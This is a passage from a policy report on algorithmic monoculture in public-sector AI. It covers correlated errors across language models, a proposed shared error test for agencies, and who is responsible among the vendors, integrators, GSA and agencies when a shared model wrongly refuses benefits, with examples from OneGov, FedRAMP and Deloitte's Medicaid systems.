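Measuring failures for individuals can also reveal problems that comparisons between groups miss. Bommasani and colleagues give an example with two groups of two people. Two algorithms fail Alice, from the first group, and Bob, from the second, and are correct for the other two people. Each group has the same failure rate under each algorithm, so the group version of the measure is 1, which indicates no problem. The individual version is 2, because half of the people are failed by both algorithms, rather than the quarter expected by chance. Many checks for discrimination compare only groups, so they would not detect this pattern.

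To find people affected by the same error at several agencies, an overseer would have to link each person's records across those agencies, which privacy rules may make difficult or impossible. Comparing groups is easier because it doesn't require linking records.

The measure does not explain why failures coincide. Bommasani and colleagues suspected that shared components would make systemic rejection more common. Their experiments generally supported this for shared training data but gave mixed results for systems built on a shared general-purpose model. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports later evidence from real employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, one vendor's algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, more than chance predicts.

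### Arbitrary refusals at scale

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) consider whether systemic rejection wrongs people in a way that a single rejection does not. They approach the question through arbitrary decisions, which they define as decisions based on a method poorly suited to the decision-maker's own aims. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in an algorithm's training data all happened to be bad employees. The algorithm could then reject every applicant from Williams, even though the college has no bearing on how well they would do the job.

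Creel and Hellman think that a single employer who uses such an algorithm does not wrong the applicants unless it discriminates by race or sex or breaks a promise. The employer is pursuing its own aims inefficiently, and it has no duty to strangers to run its business well. The applicants can try another employer with different quirks.

If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it rejects has no other employer to turn to and may lose access to work altogether. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule can't provide. Even a rule that serves the employers' interests might not be justified when the harm is so great. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that missing every opportunity can prevent a person from taking part in society as an equal, even though missing one may do no real harm.

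Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the pattern of exclusion rather than search for every arbitrary rule. Several models can be about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. In their example, one model overlooks a qualified applicant named Alice and another overlooks Juan. An employer who picks between the two models at random for each decision loses no accuracy, and both applicants still have a chance of finding work.

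Their defense of the single arbitrary decision does not apply well to government. They limit it to fields without set criteria, and note that other rights can make arbitrariness matter in itself, as in criminal justice. Legislation sets the criteria for most public benefits, and a US court can set aside an arbitrary decision. An agency that refused a pension because of the claimant's college would wrong that person even if no other agency did the same. The argument about scale still applies, so overseers have a reason to treat the same unjustified refusal at ten agencies as more serious than ten unrelated mistakes.

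Random selection would also be harder to defend in government. It could work for choosing which businesses to inspect, but a claimant who qualifies for a pension shouldn't lose it because their claim was randomly assigned to the wrong model. Agencies could get some of the same benefit without random selection by using different models for the first decision and the appeal. Errors in the two decisions would then be less correlated, provided the models make different mistakes.

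### Doubts about the danger of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan are less worried about monoculture, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof. They reject the objection that monoculture excludes the same people everywhere. They find the objection that it interferes with people's ability to improve their prospects inconclusive, and they accept part of the objection that it wastes information.

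Their reply on exclusion starts from the limited number of jobs. If two firms have one job each and three people apply, one person will be left without a job whichever algorithms the firms use. When every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a one in three chance either way. Even with a shared ranking, the runner-up rejected by the first firm gets the second job, because the first firm's choice is no longer available.

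For the same reason, they doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole ethnic group or sex. One algorithm is more likely to rank a group at the bottom than ninety algorithms are to all do so, but with separate algorithms, people can miss out without being at the bottom of any ranking, for example by coming second in all of them. Which system is riskier for a group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms' biases. A shared algorithm also need not leave the same people unemployed every year, since a reasonable one would respond to new qualifications and experience.

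If a single score follows an applicant everywhere, the applicant can't use one rejection to prepare a better application for the next employer. But the people who gain most from many separate chances tend to be those with the time and money to pursue them. A single algorithm may also attract more gaming, in which people raise their scores without becoming better candidates, though applicants who face many algorithms can still pick one to game. In government, the more worrying form of gaming is fraud, because a false document that gets past a shared model at one agency may work at every other agency that uses the model.

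Hedden and Raghavan take the information objection more seriously. Separate algorithms that make different errors can together provide more information than any one of them, an effect often called the wisdom of crowds. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that used separate algorithms made better hires than firms that shared one equally accurate algorithm.

Separate algorithms may also explore more options. If early evidence makes a good candidate look bad, a shared algorithm may never recommend that candidate again, so nobody discovers the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan modeled this with people who repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one that has done better so far. Over a long enough period, people who all share information are more likely than people divided into separate groups to misjudge which option is better. Similarly, if every agency sends its inspectors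 where one model recommends, violations elsewhere may never be recorded.

Their main answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the separate ones, for instance by averaging their scores. In the hiring simulations, the ensemble did best, with the separate algorithms close behind and the ordinary shared algorithm last. They admit that this may be impractical because somebody would still have to build all the separate algorithms. The formula for correlated reviewers also suggests that an agency would gain little by using an ensemble of ten models instead of one model if the ten mostly make the same mistakes.

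### Finding and correcting a shared error

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes follow directly from a single algorithm's ranking than when they result from many algorithms interacting. This is probably the best argument for government agencies to share a model, and some invented figures show how much this advantage could matter.

Suppose that one in a hundred wrongful refusals leads to a complaint, and that investigators need 300 complaints about a fault to recognize it. Each agency in the example makes its 50,000 wrongful refusals evenly over a year, which produces 500 complaints. If the agencies have separate models with separate faults, each fault goes unrecognized for a little over seven months, during which the agencies together make 90,000 wrongful refusals. If one fault in a shared model causes all the refusals and somebody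 pools the complaints, investigators find it in about two and a half months, after 30,000 wrongful refusals.

Those 30,000 refusals could all fall on the same 10,000 people. But by the measure of harm used earlier, sharing a model now does less harm than using separate ones, unless losing all three benefits is more than about nine times as bad as losing one. If the agencies don't pool complaints, each waits for its own 300, and the threshold goes back to three times as bad.

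The advantage therefore depends on somebody comparing complaints across agencies, which no agency has to do for its own purposes. It also depends on where the fault is, because the vendor could correct the model's misreading of a common form for every agency at once, but agencies that have each written poor instructions for the model will have to correct their own.

### How far the hiring models apply to government

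The argument that monoculture leaves the same number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if firms hired everybody who scored above a fixed threshold, a person would be more likely to find work under separate algorithms. They set this case aside because it would mean that separate algorithms created more jobs. But many public benefits work this way. The agency has to pay everyone who meets the legal conditions, so a wrongful refusal doesn't free a place for somebody else.

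They similarly concede that nothing stops every film award jury from honoring the same actor. One person can also qualify for several benefits, so for entitlements, their criticism doesn't undermine the rise from 125 people to 50,000 in the worked example. Their reasoning does apply to programs with a fixed number of places, such as a grant competition or a limited supply of housing vouchers. They leave medicine and criminal justice, which are closer to much of what government does, to later research.

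Market pressure is also weaker in government. A firm can profit by hiring good candidates whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks, which is partly why Hedden and Raghavan expect monoculture to do limited damage. An agency gains nothing comparable by finding people whom another agency wrongly refused. The limit that Kleinberg and colleagues proved also assumes that each firm chooses the advice that serves it best, but an agency's choice of model may depend on the discount that the central buyer negotiated.

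A claimant usually can't apply elsewhere. There is only one Social Security Administration, so a refusal there can close off a benefit even if no other agency uses the model. The nearest equivalent to trying another employer is an appeal, so the correlation between a decision and its review matters at least as much as the correlation between agencies. If an appeals officer relies on a case summary from the model that helped produce the refusal, the appeal may repeat the original mistake about half the time, as in the example at c = 0.5, instead of one time in twenty.

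The hiring models probably overstate the correlation between agencies' errors in one respect, because they assume every decision-maker is answering the same question. A tax agency may want to know whether a return is suspicious, while a housing agency wants to know whether a family's income is low enough. An AI model can be wrong about one and right about the other. Errors are more likely to coincide where the agencies' work has a step in common, such as reading a payslip, translating a letter or summarizing a medical file.

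A single value of c can therefore hide large differences in risk between groups of applicants. Suppose the model always misreads a type of payslip that 20,000 of the million applicants have, and all three agencies refuse those people as a result. Each agency's other 30,000 errors are spread independently among the remaining applicants. The overall correlation is about 0.39, but the 20,000 people with that type of payslip are certain to lose all three benefits, while only about 28 of the other 980,000 do. An overseer who knew only the overall correlation could not tell whom to help, and would need to test the model on different kinds of document to find out.

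## Testing whether models make the same errors

The correlation of 0.5 in the worked example was an assumption. Researchers have measured the correlation between the errors of many real models, and it ranges from about 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the models and the task. Most of these studies used exam questions or similar material instead of government cases, so agencies would still need to run their own test.

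### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. One, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to about 14,000.

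Two good models agree whenever both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 percent. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, chance agreement is 12.7 percent and the average was 42.3 percent.

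Models from the same developer agreed more often, but on Helm accuracy mattered more. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often, compared with about 2 points for a shared developer. On Hugging Face, a shared developer mattered more, adding about 6.6 points compared with about 5 for accuracy.

Models sold by different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An agency that bought both to check one against the other would mostly have received the same answers.

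In a third experiment, 20 models rated how well 60 resumes fit various jobs. Kim and colleagues then simulated employers filling the same job, each of whom interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers each picked a quarter of the applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. Using a variety of models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, and some of the 20 percent who were still excluded were probably poor candidates for the job.

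Differences in question difficulty may explain part of the agreement. If two models get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, their errors will coincide even if the models have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the data from both leaderboards with a method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

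But this method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the question looks hard and the shared mistake no longer counts as excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost unrelated. The correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models for comparison. They concluded that the Hugging Face models do share errors, roughly grouped by developer, and that the Helm data aren't enough to determine whether the models in it do.

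The cause of a shared error matters to an overseer because it affects the remedy, even though someone who loses three benefits is no better off if the case was a hard one. If a document confuses every reader, a new model won't help much, and the agency may need a clearer form. If it confuses only AI models, the agency could give those cases to its staff.

### Results from newer models

Models have improved a lot since the answers on those leaderboards were collected, but their remaining errors still overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 test pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the earlier formula for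 second opinions, one of these models would repeat about 60 percent of another's mistakes.

Using models from different companies made little difference. Among the frontier models (the most capable ones) in the study, the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using five weaker models' answers to judge which pairs were hard. This only partly addresses the point made by Jo and colleagues, since some questions may be hard in ways the weaker models' answers don't reveal.

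Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. Nine independent models of the same quality would have been right roughly 94 percent of the time.

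Kohli also found that people were more independent than the models, with human panels worth about four to six independent votes. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

Forecasting avoids that problem because events show which forecasts were right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

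*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is the closest of these tests to an agency's work. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one.

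A system that picks among several models' answers can't be right when all the answers are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent. This was about 2.5 times the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models, so an overseer who looks only at the average correlation could underestimate how often every model fails. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.

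### Predictions about people

Agencies also use statistical tools to make predictions about individuals, such as who is likely to need help or repay a loan. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, such as predicting a person's income bracket from census answers. They investigated two opposite concerns. One is that models are so alike that the same people lose out everywhere. The other, known as model multiplicity, is that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's result depends on which one the decision-maker happened to choose.

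To separate these effects from differences in quality, they compared models whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. They also tried four variations of the prompt, with changes such as its format, its wording and the order of the facts about each person. The results gave some support to both concerns. The models were similar, but they rarely all gave the same person the bad outcome. Changing the prompt also changed some of a single model's predictions.

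Any two models can be highly correlated even if few people are refused by every model. Adding models makes it more likely that at least one will accept a given person. A government with two or three vendors should therefore expect more people to be refused by every model than a researcher testing dozens would find.

Changing the prompt seems to add less variety to written text. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that models produced a much narrower range of text than their training data contained. For example, they wrote only positive reviews of books that had divided readers. Changing the prompts and the settings that control randomness was not enough to restore the variety. Two agencies that write their own prompts for the same model therefore shouldn't assume that its case summaries will have different flaws.

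### One vendor's decisions about real applicants

Benchmark tests can't show whether shared errors lead to repeated refusals for real people. The best evidence on that comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to recognize people who play like that employer's current employees. It keeps an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who applies to several employers in that time is mostly judged on the same results.

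The 4 percent of ten-time applicants whom the algorithms recommended rejecting everywhere amounts to about 21 people, because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. On average, the algorithms recommended rejecting 41.8 percent of applications. If every position had that rate and the decisions were independent, about 0.02 percent of people would be recommended for rejection at all ten, or fewer than one of the 522. The result for four applications is more reliable because nearly 36,000 people applied to exactly four positions. The algorithms recommended rejecting about 10 percent of them at all four, compared with about 3 percent by the same rough calculation.

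For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The companies' decisions matched the pattern expected if each had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so few were weak enough for every employer to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, and even employers that decide independently would tend to reject some of the same people. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the correlation is due to the shared vendor.

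Bommasani and colleagues also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant passed at least 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs similar to those they had already sought, applicants had to apply for 25 jobs to bring their chance of failing them all below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have been enough.

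Some of this applies directly to government hiring, since eight of the ten largest federal agencies were using algorithms from another hiring vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. The findings also suggest that giving each agency its own version of a model may not make the decisions independent if the versions rely on the same information about a person.

The study can't show how often a shared model would wrongly refuse public benefits. The pymetrics algorithms score games and are not language models. Bommasani and colleagues also had no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so they could count repeated rejections but not repeated mistakes. An agency can more easily identify mistakes, because an expert can often work out who qualifies for a benefit.

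### Different vendors' readings of policy

Another study of federal work seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had several vendors' models use the same detailed checklist to score 91 AI policies on five dimensions: antitrust, economic resilience, civil and human rights, safety and security, and national security. They then repeated this with 883 more documents.

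Grok typically put more than 70 percent of its total score for a policy on one dimension. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to identify several aims in a policy. One test document was a Biden administration rule, since revoked, governing which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. All three models described it as a national security policy when asked a general question. With the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity, compliance and audit requirements, while Grok still treated it mainly as an export control.

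These differences are compatible with the evidence of correlated errors. Carvão and colleagues measured how the models divided their attention, and many of the dimensions they scored have no single right answer. Two models can emphasize different parts of a rule and still misread the same clause. A correlation of 0.56 also allows for plenty of disagreement. Some models from different companies were also alike, with ChatGPT resembling Claude, and Grok resembling two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi.

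Carvão and colleagues don't claim to know whether the differences come from training, product design or the instructions that vendors add. They advise agencies to document the model, version and prompts they use, and any checks they made. An agency that summarizes public comments should probably also run a second vendor's model on a sample of them, because an official who reads only one summary can't tell what it left out.

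### What a second vendor adds

Using a second vendor's model reduces shared errors compared with running the same model twice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was about 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models.

Agencies would benefit more from comparing the two models' answers than from letting them vote. Suppose a model makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 (8 percent) wrong. The agency runs a second model on the same cases, and an official reads every case on which the two disagree. The table uses the correlations and accuracy that Hossain and colleagues measured, and assumes the official always decides correctly.

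| Which cases the official reads | Cases to read | Errors found, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 650 | 52 |
| Disagreements with another company's frontier model | 650 | 320 |
| Disagreements with a weaker model | 3,500 | 440 |
| Disagreements with an equally accurate, fully independent model | 1,500 | 740 |

For the same amount of reading, the second frontier model finds about six times as many errors as random checks. It misses about 480 errors because both models give the same wrong answer, so the agency should still check a sample of the cases where they agree. The weaker model finds more errors because its mistakes are less correlated with the first model's, but it is wrong so often that officials have to read about five times as many cases.

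An agency should choose a second model based on how its errors differ from the first model's on the agency's own cases. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using a checking model from another family did not reduce the number of errors it shared with the original judge. Of the six arrangements tested, the one with the least overlap in errors improved results the most, by 10 points, and the one with the most overlap improved them the least, by 3 points.

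Choosing a group of models for their measured differences can reduce wrong majority answers, though sometimes only slightly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups chosen this way gave fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was 0.2 per 100 questions on one benchmark and 4.3 on a very difficult one, where the chosen groups also failed to reach a majority more often. Those additional unresolved cases could be acceptable in an agency that sends such cases to staff.

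Agencies also need to check that the second product uses a different model. As the Perplexity and Copilot examples showed, a new supplier may be selling access to a model that the agency already has. Under the newer OneGov agreements, an agency could order a second vendor's model only for checks.

Other remedies will often be cheaper. If the first model misunderstands an instruction, the agency can rewrite the instruction. If the model doesn't know a recent rule, the agency can supply the text. The Colombian study likewise recommends using better individual models or grounding them in source material rather than taking votes. A second vendor doesn't help when the source information is wrong. For example, two models given the same incorrect wage record will both calculate the wrong benefit. Human review is better for cases that are unusual or have serious consequences, provided the reviewer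 reads the original documents before seeing the model's answer.

### A common test for agencies

Agencies could measure their shared errors by running the same set of cases through their own systems. Invented applicants would be the simplest, because agencies could compare results case by case without linking anyone's records. The cases should concentrate on steps the agencies share, such as working out monthly income from a payslip. Invented documents tend to be tidier than real ones, so the agencies should add some real closed cases with identifying details removed, where the law allows it.

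To set the correct answer for each test case, two experts should decide it independently, without AI, and a third should settle any disagreement. Some cases have no agreed answer. Propel's *Beyond Average* presents five invented food-benefit cases on which experienced people reach different conclusions. Agencies should analyze such cases separately, because a disputed answer isn't necessarily an error. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case every system that answers correctly will appear to have made the same mistake. An audit in the study of numerical estimates flagged 5.5 percent of its questions for possible errors in the key.

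An AI model shouldn't do the grading, because it would hide the errors that the test is meant to find. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, partly because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one.

Each agency would first run the test cases on its normal system, with its own prompts, documents and settings, and then repeat them with a standard prompt. If two agencies share errors only in the second run, their own prompts are probably making their errors differ. If they share errors in both runs, the model or the documents are the more likely cause. Each agency should run the cases more than once to measure random variation, and record the exact model version and prompt. Some staff should also decide the cases without AI, because officials make correlated errors too. USAi's testing console could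 handle some of this testing.

An analyst would put the results in a table with a row for each case and a column for each agency. The analyst could then calculate how often each pair of agencies errs on the same case and how often all of them do, and compare both figures with the rates expected by chance. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the comparison in advance and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. For agencies, that could mean calculating the rates expected by chance once from overall error rates and again within groups of similarly difficult cases, using the staff's results to judge difficulty.

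The analyst should treat each case as one observation, no matter how many models answered it. Hossain and colleagues found that counting every model's answer as separate evidence produced a statistically significant difference in up to 28 percent of comparisons where a case-by-case test found none.

The invented results below show why the table should also record the type of document. Agencies A and B use the same model, and Agency C uses a model from another vendor.

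| Document | Cases | A wrong | B wrong | C wrong | All three wrong | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard payslip | 600 | 18 | 18 | 24 | 0 | 15 |
| Handwritten employer's letter | 200 | 40 | 44 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Payslip that includes back pay | 200 | 60 | 58 | 10 | 4 | 12 |

All three agencies were wrong about 21 of the handwritten letters, whereas fewer than two such cases would be expected if their errors were independent. But the staff also struggled with these letters, so changing vendors would probably help little, and the agencies might do better to ask employers for a typed form. On payslips with back pay, A and B did far worse than C and the staff. If the errors persist with the standard prompt, the vendor should investigate the model. Until the problem is fixed, A and B could send those payslips to staff or to C's model.

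The agencies should also break down the results by demographic group and by task, because totals can hide problems. With all pymetrics positions combined, Black applicants' selection rate passed the usual US test for adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6 percent of those with enough data failed it.

Failures that affect every agency may be rare, so a small test can miss them. If 300 representative cases produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 people in a million. With 3,000 cases, that upper limit falls to about 0.1 percent. Agencies that can't test that many could include extra examples of documents they already suspect of causing errors, as long as they don't treat the resulting error rate as the rate for all claimants.

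The agencies should keep most of the cases secret, so vendors can't train their models on them, and replace some each year. They also need to repeat the test when a vendor changes the model, because the new version may get different cases wrong. Someone at GSA or OMB would have to combine the results and send each shared error to whoever can correct it, whether that is the vendor, one agency or the office that designed the form.

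## Deciding who is responsible when the model is wrong

An agency that finds an error must work out who can correct it, who pays for the correction and who owes the claimant an answer. With a shared model, these are often different organizations, and each can plausibly say that another is responsible.

### One refusal and seven parties

Suppose a woman applies for help with her rent. Her latest payslip includes three months of back pay, and the language model that summarizes her documents lists the whole amount as her normal monthly income. A caseworker reads the summary, concludes that she earns too much and refuses her claim.

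Only the developer can retrain the model. The developer has test results and complaints from other customers, but it may not know that this agency uses the model to read payslips, let alone how the program defines income. The claimant has no contract with the developer, and an agency that bought the model through a reseller has its main contract with the reseller. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model are "pretty harsh". A commentary in Lawfare objected that the administration had not acted to impose any.

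The cloud host runs the model on its servers and controls security, uptime and the choice of versions. It is responsible under its own contract for outages and data breaches, but it would have little reason to know that the model had misread a payslip. The reseller takes the order, passes on the license and sends the invoice. The agency's clearest contractual claim may be against the reseller, which can't change the model or the software.

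The integrator is the firm that built the agency's application around the model. It wrote the prompt, chose which documents to send to the model and designed the caseworker's screen. An added instruction to report back pay separately might have prevented the refusal. But the integrator is responsible only for what its contract specifies. If the contract didn't mention back pay, the integrator can treat the correction as new work and charge for it.

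GSA, as the central buyer, controls the common contract terms and knows which agencies ordered under them, but it never sees the claim. It answers to Congress and its inspector general for the quality of the deal. The ordering agency chose to use the model for this purpose, decided how much testing and human review to require, and holds the claimant's records. It can reverse the refusal, and any appeal or lawsuit will normally be against it.

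The caseworker signed the refusal and could have opened the payslip. Governments often make caseworkers formally responsible for such decisions. Michigan's Auditor General, Ringler (2026), describes local eligibility specialists as responsible for deciding Medicaid claims, assisted by a computer system. But a caseworker with a long queue may trust a clear summary, and one who notices the error can correct only that claim. The next claimant with back pay will have the same problem until the integrator or the developer fixes it.

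Who should act depends on the cause. If the model misreads back pay even when the prompt explains it, the developer has to correct the model. If a better prompt solves the problem, the integrator can change the prompt. If the agency never tested payslips with back pay, its own approval process also failed. The agency has to at least start this diagnosis, because nobody else has both the documents and the correct answer.

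### Who can enforce OneGov's terms

Officials and vendors disagree about how much power an ordering agency has over its vendor under OneGov. In FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*, Mike Horton, former acting chief AI officer at the Transportation Department, argued that a general contract leaves out what each agency needs the product to do. He also feared that GSA's contracting officers would stand between the agency and the vendor. To be efficient, he said, "I have to have the hammer at the point where I need them".

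The long-standing rules for Schedule orders support part of his complaint. An agency's contracting officer can decide disputes about how a contractor performed that agency's order and can terminate the order for cause. Disputes about the terms of the Schedule contract itself go to GSA's contracting officer. In *Sharp Electronics v. McHugh* (2013), a case about copiers leased to the Army, a federal appeals court held that GSA's officer must also decide a performance dispute if it depends on what the Schedule contract means.

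An agency could therefore act alone if a vendor missed a training date set in the order. If it believed that repeated misreadings of payslips broke a term GSA had negotiated, it might have to ask GSA for a decision. Horton's argument about tailored requirements is weaker, because an agency can add requirements to an order if they don't conflict with the Schedule contract. But a vendor that charges $1 has little reason to accept demanding requirements, and the agency gains nothing by withholding the dollar. Usage-based pricing gives agencies more influence, since a vendor loses revenue when a dissatisfied agency uses its product less.

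Lawrence Hale, a senior official in GSA's technology purchasing office, said that GSA doesn't see itself as a "middle-man for day-to-day product support". Agencies deal directly with manufacturers and their partners, and handle mission-specific work such as data use, integration and deployment themselves. A person involved in vendors' talks with GSA similarly told FedScoop that agencies with a problem "call us; they don't call GSA".

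That is probably accurate about support, but Horton was asking what happens when the vendor doesn't cooperate. Hale himself described GSA's role as negotiating "pricing, terms, and accountability up front", so the agency would be relying on terms that GSA wrote. Direct contact also makes it harder for agencies to recognize a problem they have in common. If ten of them each report the payslip problem to the vendor, only the vendor can see that all ten have it.

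Felipe Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, said that "agencies own their accountability and performance". Agencies do have that responsibility to the public, but they can't retrain the model, and their responsibility to claimants doesn't cancel the seller's duties to them. Millon also acknowledged that most of OpenAI's OneGov contracts still involved a reseller at the time. At the Department of Health and Human Services, OpenAI provided training and support while Carahsoft, a large government reseller, provided the contract. The department would have to enforce that contract against Carahsoft, even if only OpenAI could correct the fault. Ordering directly from OpenAI under the newer agreement would remove that step.

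### Reusing another agency's security review

Agencies can also mistake a security approval for evidence that a product gives correct answers, particularly when many agencies rely on the same approval. FedRAMP's *Agency Authorization Playbook* describes a "do once, use many" approach, in which one agency or a group of agencies reviews and authorizes a cloud product. FedRAMP's director must ensure that this authorization can support a "presumption of adequacy", meaning that other agencies should normally accept the assessment instead of repeating it. The next agency reads the existing file, decides how to configure the product and signs its own authorization.

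The presumption also covers the services a product is built on. In Federal News Network's *OMB’s new FedRAMP policy takes aim at the pain points*, an OMB official said agencies should have the same confidence in the authorized services that a supplier builds on. An agency that buys a claims application could therefore rely on separate reviews of the application, the model service and the cloud without having done any of them. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a public preview of new rules, would bar agencies from adding security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

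Reusing security reviews makes sense because encryption that protects tax records will usually protect housing records too, but accuracy depends much more on the task. The White House's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* describes FedRAMP's primary purpose as helping agencies choose cloud services with appropriate safeguards for their information. Security reviewers check a product's "integrity", but they use the word to mean preventing improper changes to data, so a model that misreads an unaltered payslip could pass.

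The names of the authorization levels can add to the confusion. By early 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise, Perplexity and Gemini for Government had "Low" authorizations. The level reflects how much harm a security failure would do, not how often the model is wrong.

According to Carahsoft's *FedRAMP Sponsoring Agency Roles Responsibilities*, the agency that first authorizes a product isn't responsible for monitoring it for other agencies that rely on its work. Each agency must do its own monitoring. An accuracy test isn't a security requirement, so the proposed limit on additional requirements shouldn't stop an agency from insisting on one.

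### Deloitte's Medicaid systems

The best-documented case of one supplier serving many separately accountable governments is Deloitte, a consulting firm. It builds and runs the systems that many states use to decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. These systems apply coded rules rather than a language model, and each state has its own version, so a fault in one doesn't automatically exist in the others. But responsibility is divided in much the same way as with a shared model.

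In 2024, KFF Health News' *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems* counted 25 states with Deloitte contracts for these systems. Those states had 53 million Medicaid enrollees in April 2023. The reporters found that the systems had sent people incorrect notices, mailed paperwork to the wrong addresses and frozen for hours, although a Deloitte executive called the complaint about freezing hyperbole. In Colorado, one notice from December 2019 asked for a reply by September 2011. Auditors there found problems in 67 percent of the notices they sampled in 2020 and 90 percent in 2023.

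Failures to recognize disabilities also appeared in several states. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* reports that in September 2025 Michigan denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medications a day. According to her lawyer, the system had not registered her disability, so it counted all her earnings instead of half. The state approved her in January 2026, after months of appeals. Texas enrolled Lilly Livingston, who has Down syndrome, in a limited women's health program. Advocates in Michigan reported that people with disabilities there were losing full coverage and ending up in a similar family planning program.

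A Deloitte spokesperson said the company found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" of disabled people, and that states own the systems and set their specifications. Michigan was not aware of any systemic problem. Texas confirmed that it had put Livingston in the wrong program. It denied that she lost coverage, but her lawyer says she did.

Similar errors don't prove that the states had the same faulty code, because Medicaid's disability rules are complicated and another contractor might also have programmed them badly. But Deloitte did build Tennessee's system on components from Georgia's, according to court documents cited in KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*.

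### Who paid for the corrections

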